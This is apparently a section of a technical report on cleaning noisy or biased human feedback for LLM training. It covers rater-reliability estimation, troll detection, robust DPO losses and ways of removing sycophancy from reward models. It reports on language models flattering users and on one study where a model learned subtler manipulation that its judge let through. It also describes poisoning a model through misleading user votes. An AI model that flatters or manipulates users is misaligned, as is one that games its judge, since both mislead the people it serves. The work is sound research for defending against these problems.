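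The results with artificial errors are more trustworthy than those with real complaints. People agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether the artificial errors had been fixed (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but for real complaints the kappa was only 0.24. Some apparent failures on real complaints may therefore be mistakes about which answer was correct.

The judge's errors are probably systematic. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. A filter that keeps only the reactions a judge agrees with is therefore most likely to discard complaints that contain something the judge doesn't know. This may help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found mixed benefits from real complaints, since that study relied on automatic scoring.

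Jin and colleagues' filter carries a similar risk. They kept a pair only if the original answer scored at least −1 and the rewrite scored 0 to 1 points higher. They set the upper limit because large gaps often come from ambiguous prompts. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the rewrites in the remaining pairs have a 50% to 73% chance of being preferred, according to the reward model. The filter removes many dubious pairs, but it also removes rewrites that the reward model scores far above the original.

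Filtering by a judge can backfire in another way. Williams and colleagues found that their model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judge let through. Persona vectors can flag training examples that lean towards sycophancy, but they are used to assess the answers and don't show whether the user's reaction was fair.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

When several people judge the same pair, a developer can use their disagreements to estimate how much to trust each of them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a statistical method that goes back to 1979. It assumes that each pair has a true preference that nobody observes, and that each rater reports it with some typical pattern of errors. The calculation alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

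1. Estimate the probability of each possible true preference from the votes and the current estimates of the raters' accuracy.
2. Update each rater's accuracy by comparing their votes with those probabilities.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the two weaker raters choose the warm, false reply about pasta and the stronger one chooses the correct reply, a majority vote picks the false one. Assume there are no ties and each reply was equally likely to be better before the vote. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct reply is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the false one is. The method therefore gives the correct reply an 80% chance of being better.

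Huang and colleagues also reduce the influence of contested pairs. They measure consistency, s, as 1 minus the entropy of the weighted votes, so s is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the votes split evenly. The pair's weight in training is:

weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

The setting λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. Since the formula gives ½ when s is 0, even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. The method drops pairs with an estimated tie from the training data, but only reduces the effect of other doubtful labels.

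Such methods can correct for careless raters, but not for a bias that most raters share. If two-thirds of the raters consistently choose the more flattering answer, the methods will tend to treat flattery as the true preference and rate the honest minority as unreliable. They also need several votes on the same pair, but a thumbs rating normally comes from one person about an answer that nobody else saw.

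Another approach is to look for raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this in two public datasets. In one, a rater saw the same greeting and the same friendly reply three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Among prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

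Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who contradicted themselves tended to be more permissive, with the less consistent half giving harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift produced by filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

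Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a directional bias rather than random noise. Part of it may come from how they measure consistency. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 can hardly contradict themselves, so strict raters can look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. Consistent raters can also have poor judgement, since someone who always prefers flattery will pass every consistency test.

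Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal traits that reliably predicted which raters would be inconsistent, and inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by screening out an identifiable group of bad raters. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

### Users who rate in bad faith

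Some users deliberately give false feedback. Meta researchers studied these users when the company released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public and hoped to improve it from conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) divides users into "helpers", who act in good faith, and "trolls", who are careless or malicious.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix to see whether a program could tell trolls from honest users. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each imaginary user, and made half the users trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. Some other trolls marked everything as safe, while others submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked those as safe.

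The researchers trained a classifier on part of the data and used it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every message had a predicted label. They could then remove individual labels that conflicted with the predictions, remove every label from users with too many conflicts, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data.

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who submit only unsafe messages, marked safe |
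|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped, but removing entire users worked worse against ordinary trolls than removing single labels, because even trolls gave some correct labels. Combining the two approaches worked best against most types of troll. Against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages, no method did better than leaving the data alone, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the data lacked correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages, so the classifier had nothing to compare them with. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-up only to manipulative answers would present a similar problem.

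Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's users. It scores a message partly by its own content and partly by the user's other messages:

trust = α × score of this message + (1 − α) × average score of the user's other messages

Setting α to 0.5 gives equal weight to a message's own score and the average score of the user's other messages, so a message that scores 0.6 from a user whose other messages average 0.2 gets a trust score of 0.4. Combining the scores this way identified low-quality messages better than judging each message separately. But the researchers were detecting bad messages, and they had no ratings from these users to check.

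*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) argues that this kind of cross-checking depends on having plenty of honest users. It proposes a method, related to those used for scoring essays marked by several examiners, that models how each type of rater behaves. The method inferred accurate labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls behaved consistently. If a troll always reverses the truth, for example, the method can learn this and correct for it. It did less well when most users answered at random, because random answers contain no information about the correct label.

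A more recent method, in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), learns a trust value α for each rater together with the reward model. The probability that a rater prefers the first of two options becomes:

P = σ(α × (R₁ − R₂))

A rater with a positive α broadly agrees with the shared reward R, and one with an α near zero has almost no influence. The method reverses the votes of a rater with a negative α. The formula gives the same predictions if every α and every reward changes sign, so the data alone can't show which group of raters is honest. The method resolves this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. If most users reward flattery, it could reverse the votes of those who don't.

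Even a large majority of honest users may not be enough protection. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user's votes could change the claims in a small language model's answers to all users. The effect depended mainly on the absolute number of misleading votes, so adding honest votes weakened it very little. Honest users mostly vote on other subjects, and those votes don't train the model to reject a particular false claim. The effect was weaker in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice questions, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services.

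Limiting each user's contribution is more useful than collecting more votes. If a developer counts no more than five ratings per account, someone who wants to add 100 needs 20 accounts, and logins, bot protection and rate limits make those harder to obtain. A limit also helps when everyone is honest, because it stops a few very active users from setting the standard for everyone else. *WildReward* compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and found that reward models trained on data from more users consistently performed better.

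### What developers disclose about filtering

Companies reveal much less about their filtering than academic researchers do. Anthropic says it separates thumbs feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. For business products, it also removes the link to the customer's ID. These rules protect privacy, but they make it harder to judge a rating by the rater's past behaviour. Anthropic could limit or screen ratings before it removes the ID, but its help pages don't mention this or any filtering by tone.

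LMArena's September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the Chatbot Arena rankings. When LMArena tests an unreleased model, it removes personal information from the conversation data and shares the data with the developer to help improve the model. The policy has no rule for excluding votes because of the voter's behaviour or tone. The site does have defences against bots and malicious users, so the policy doesn't fully describe how it screens votes. OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o update describe a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not how the company cleaned the ratings before training on them.

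The research papers disclose their rules but seldom measure how those rules interact with tone. *WildReward* prints its classifier's full instructions and reports little noise in a sample of 100 labels. It doesn't report how many positive labels depended on emotional wording, or whether the classifier was equally accurate for blunt and effusive users. Its Chinese and English conversations would allow a comparison between two languages with different habits of politeness, but the paper doesn't include one.

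## Correcting the reward model or the training loss

Filtering misses some wrong labels and removes some correct ones. Developers can instead keep the imperfect data and either adjust the training loss for the errors they expect or make the reward model less sensitive to flattery.

### Losses that assume a known error rate

DPO learns from the margin m, which measures how much more the policy favours the answer labelled better than the one labelled worse, relative to the starting model. Its loss on one pair is L(m) = −log σ(m). If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, a developer can add the loss for the opposite label, L(−m), in one of two ways:

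conservative DPO = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

robust DPO = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced the second formula, robust DPO, in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), and they credit the first, conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Conservative DPO assumes that every label has a small chance of being wrong, which keeps the policy from fitting any label too confidently. Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels, so that the loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels.

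Suppose the policy favours the correct pasta reply by a margin of 1, and 20% of labels are reversed. Ordinary DPO's loss would be 0.313 on a correct label. Robust DPO's loss would be −0.020 on a correct label and 1.647 on a reversed one. With 80% of labels correct and 20% reversed, robust DPO's average loss is 0.313, the same as ordinary DPO's loss on a correct label.

The formulas also imply that, with unlimited data, a policy trained with ordinary DPO would learn q, the share of recorded comparisons that the correct reply wins. Robust DPO divides the distance between q and 50% by (1 − 2ε), and conservative DPO multiplies that distance by (1 − 2ε). The table applies this to two earlier examples. In the first, 20% of labels are reversed at random. In the second, raters wrongly choose the charming reply in a quarter of the cases where the correct one should win, so 15% of all labels are wrong.

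| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply should win | 70% | 60% |
| Labels record, and ordinary DPO learns | 62% | 45% |
| Conservative DPO learns | 57% | 46.5% |
| Robust DPO learns | 70% | 43% |

Robust DPO recovers the right answer when the errors are random. When the errors all favour the more charming response, it makes the result worse, even if the developer knows the exact overall error rate. Neither formula can move a preference from one side of 50% to the other, so they can't restore a ranking that flattery has reversed.

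Chowdhury and colleagues assume the developer knows ε, though they say they tune it in practice by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on data held out from training. Cross-validation won't reveal a bias that the held-out labels share. They also prove, for a simplified class of policies, that random label errors multiply the bound on the policy's estimation error by 1 / (1 − 2ε). Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a 40% error rate requires 25 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound as error-free labels.

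### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single error rate is unrealistic if distracted or irritated raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each pair, using the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the model's own scores for them. If p is the policy's probability that the labelled winner is better, the loss is:

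−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], with a different ε for each pair

This reduces the influence of labels to which the policy assigns a low probability of being right. If that probability is 10% and ε is 20%, the label has less than a quarter of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO. When ε is 50%, the label has no influence, and above 50% the method trains the policy towards the opposite label.

None of the features measures tone. A developer could add one, such as how much the two answers differ in warmth, but by design, the method uses features that stay the same if the answers swap places. It could learn that labels are less reliable when one answer is much warmer, but not that the errors favour the warmer answer. Recording which answer is warmer would still leave a harder problem, because if warm answers win often, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether raters are making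 mistakes or the warm answers are better.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, don't use such features. RW-DPO gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and replaces p, the model's probability for the labelled preference, with wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). A weight of 1 leaves the label unchanged, ½ removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. The method first trains an ordinary DPO model, then lowers the weights of labels that strongly contradict that model's preferences, and repeats. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

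They compared several methods by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on about 20,000 comparisons, with some labels reversed at random. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's responses to those from ordinary DPO trained without the added errors, so 50% means the two did equally well.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
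| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative and robust DPO both received the true error rate, but conservative DPO still did worse than no correction. This fits the calculation above, in which conservative DPO weakens a preference that the noise has already weakened. PLC-DPO, an earlier method, mixes each label with its opposite in a proportion that depends on the margin.

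PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, with 53.8% and 52.8% respectively, so their advantage on reversed labels doesn't show that they repaired the data. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others, so much of its advantage must come from something other than finding the added errors. It may be reducing the influence of labels that were already doubtful, or simply restraining the training.

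A simulation by Luo and colleagues more closely resembles contamination by tone. They made labeling errors depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as if raters were wrong more often about cheerful answers, and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. With correct labels, the average angle was 0.153. With the errors, it was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.592 for robust DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, so all three methods left most of the distortion in place.

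RW-DPO depends on its first model's preferences being roughly correct, and Luo and colleagues note that errors tied to a feature can prevent this even when they affect only a minority of labels. A model that has learned to favour flattery will rate the honest labels as unlikely to be correct and reduce their weight.

Any method is also limited in what it can infer from one label. Suppose careful raters would prefer the correct reply 60% of the time, and each label has a 50% chance of being reversed. Even someone who knew the 60% figure would be wrong 40% of the time about whether a particular label had been reversed.

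### Hiding flattery from the reward model

A developer who already suspects flattery can target it directly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to predict raters' choices while making it hard to tell from the model's internal activity which answer is sycophantic. They call the method DIR. In simplified form, it maximises:

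I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted preference; flattery)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Unlike simple correlation, it also captures relationships that do not follow a straight line. The parameter λ sets how heavily the method penalises information about flattery.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for a large model, so the researchers estimate an upper bound for the second term. They train a small classifier to predict which of two answers is sycophantic from the difference between the model's internal representations of them. The penalty is the average log-probability the classifier gives to the true label, minus the average it gives to labels drawn at random from the same batch. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the true label a probability of 90% produces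 a penalty of 1.10, and one that always gives each label 50% produces a penalty of zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails.

To test the method, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to answers in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They contaminated 20%, 40% or 80% of the data. Within the contaminated part, the phrase appeared in the chosen answer 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and otherwise in the rejected one. They then measured how often each reward model picked the better answer, first on ordinary pairs and then on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer began with the phrase. These are the results when the phrase favoured the chosen answer 70% of the time:

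| Contaminated share | Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | 85.2% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | Adversarial | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | Ordinary | 84.4% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| 40% | Adversarial | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| 80% | Adversarial | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

At the highest contamination level, the phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points and DIR's by only 1.0. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses everything the reward model represents without targeting a particular bias, performed almost as well as DIR and beat it in one of the adversarial tests. DIR was the most accurate method on adversarial pairs in eight of the nine combinations of settings, and on ordinary pairs in five.

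In the adversarial test, the phrase always appears in the worse answer, so a high score doesn't show whether the reward model ignores the phrase or penalizes it. Some results suggest that it penalizes the phrase. When 80% of the data was contaminated and the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, DIR scored 86.2% on ordinary pairs and 90.3% on adversarial ones. A reward model that ignored the phrase should do about equally well on both, although differences between the pairs could account for part of the gap. Putting the phrase in front of the better answer would have tested whether the model penalizes it.

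Real flattery is also harder to label than one fixed sentence, and DIR requires labels showing which answer in each pair contains flattery. Even for length, which a program can measure exactly, DIR only reduced the correlation with reward from 0.533 to 0.468.

### Penalising or erasing a sycophancy signal

Developers can also correct a reward model after its training has finished. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers inside a reward model. They subtracted the probe's score S from the reward R:

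corrected reward = R − λS

They set λ so that, on average, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did across answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than average therefore lost 0.75 standard deviations of reward.

In the test, a model commented on 300 poems after the user had said "I really like the poem", said "I really dislike the poem", or given no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive, and the researchers measured how much more often the comments became more positive after praise than after dislike. When they used the original reward to choose among up to 32 answers, this gap widened as the number of answers grew, but with the corrected reward it narrowed. They didn't train a language model on the corrected reward, so it is unknown whether a model trained that way could learn flattery that the probe misses.

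Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried erasing the signal instead of penalising it. They used the same averaging as the persona vector method to find a direction p, of length one, that separates answers agreeing with a user's suggestion from answers that don't. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along it:

new activation = h − (p · h)p

The researchers tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions to which the user had added "I think the answer is" and one of the options. Before any correction, the models favoured a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions that each could answer on its own. One of them, a Skywork model that Luo and colleagues also used as the judge in their fine-tuning experiment, did so 31% of the time, so a high win rate in that experiment does not rule out sycophancy.

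Erasing the direction had uneven effects. The table averages results over four sets of questions, weighted equally. A model "gives in" if it would have chosen the correct answer but switches to the user's wrong one. It "accepts help" if it would have been wrong but switches to the user's correct answer.

| Reward model | Gives in, before | Gives in, after | Accepts help, before | Accepts help, after |
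|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Across the five models, the rate of giving in fell by an average of about 6 percentage points, and the rate of accepting help fell by about 24. The worst result came from the AllenAI model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its rate of giving in rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its rate of accepting help fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. On the other three sets, this model gave in less often after the change.

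Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful information inside these reward models, so removing the agreement also damages the useful information. The same technique worked much better on hedging, which is a matter of tone. The models gave lower scores to correct answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", which reduced the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. After the researchers erased the hedging direction, the drop was under 2 points for every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark did not change. An unwanted preference about tone may therefore be easier to remove than one for agreement.

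### Agreement and warmth that the user deserves

These results support a serious objection to penalising agreement, which is that users are often right. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to an answer that confirms a true claim and 0.6 to one that needlessly disputes it. For a false claim, it gives 0.9 to agreement and 0.6 to a correction. Subtracting 0.5 from every agreeing answer makes the correction score higher on the false claim, by 0.6 to 0.4, but it also makes the needless challenge score higher on the true claim, by 0.6 to 0.5. A penalty between 0.3 and 0.4 would get both right, but a developer can't count on any single penalty working across thousands of prompts.

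A better penalty for agreement applies only when the user is wrong, as in the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived. But when most claims are true, even a good fact-checking program will mark many true claims as false. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true and the program is right 95% of the time about both true and false ones. It would mark 45 true claims and 95 false ones as false. If the assistant agreed with all 1,000 claims, about a third of the penalties would be for agreeing with true ones.

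Developers could reduce the harm by penalising only answers where the checker is confident, and by measuring both kinds of error. Fein and colleagues measure both by including users who are right as well as users who are wrong in their tests. The poem test doesn't, because it measures how much a stated opinion sways the feedback, not whether the feedback is deserved.

If sycophantic training examples are usually warm and honest ones usually dry, a probe meant to detect sycophancy may learn to detect warmth instead. A penalty based on that probe would make the assistant colder without making it more honest. Training the probe on pairs of responses that match in tone but differ in agreement would help it distinguish sycophancy from warmth.

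The objection is a good reason for rejecting a blanket penalty, but not for leaving the reward unchanged. A reward model that favours agreement also makes mistakes, and these mistakes affect the users who most need a correction.

### A sycophancy score in OpenAI's training

OpenAI used a similar penalty after the GPT-4o episode. According to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company scored answers to conversations resembling real ChatGPT use for how sycophantic they were, and used the score as a reward signal in training.

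In OpenAI's own tests on a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users than with GPT-4o.

A drop that large in live traffic is more persuasive than the score on fixed prompts because the conversations were real. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. The figures also measure only unwanted agreement, not whether GPT-5 became more likely to dispute true claims, as happened when Fein and colleagues erased the agreement direction. And if the grader used in training resembles the one used in testing, both will miss the same kinds of flattery.

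### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting leaves both the labels and the reward unchanged. Two research groups, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, described it in 2025. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training, such as "Agree with the user even when they are wrong," and removes it afterward.

The method works because training changes a model most when the model was unlikely to give the example answer. Suppose a model would give the flattering pasta reply 20% of the time. Fine-tuning on that reply produces a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.61 and pushes the model strongly towards flattery. If the prompt includes an instruction to flatter and the model would then give the reply 90% of the time, the loss is only 0.11, so training changes the model little. Training can also tie the flattery to the instruction, which makes the model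 less likely to flatter when the instruction is absent.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, among other behaviours, and found that it reduced unwanted behaviour without greatly weakening the skills they wanted the model to learn. Instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection.

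The method is appealing for feedback data because the developer doesn't have to decide which individual answers are sycophantic. It also doesn't penalize agreement, although a model trained this way might learn less from examples where agreement was right. But the developer still has to name the trait, so an instruction about flattery would do little to prevent a habit nobody suspected, such as the goodbyes in Meta's hearts experiment.

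The explanation also fits fine-tuning on example answers better than it fits DPO. DPO compares the policy with a reference model that receives the same instruction, so the margin starts at zero whether or not the prompt asks for flattery. The first training steps therefore weight a flattering label as heavily as they would without the instruction, so any protection has to come from the model learning to flatter only when told to.
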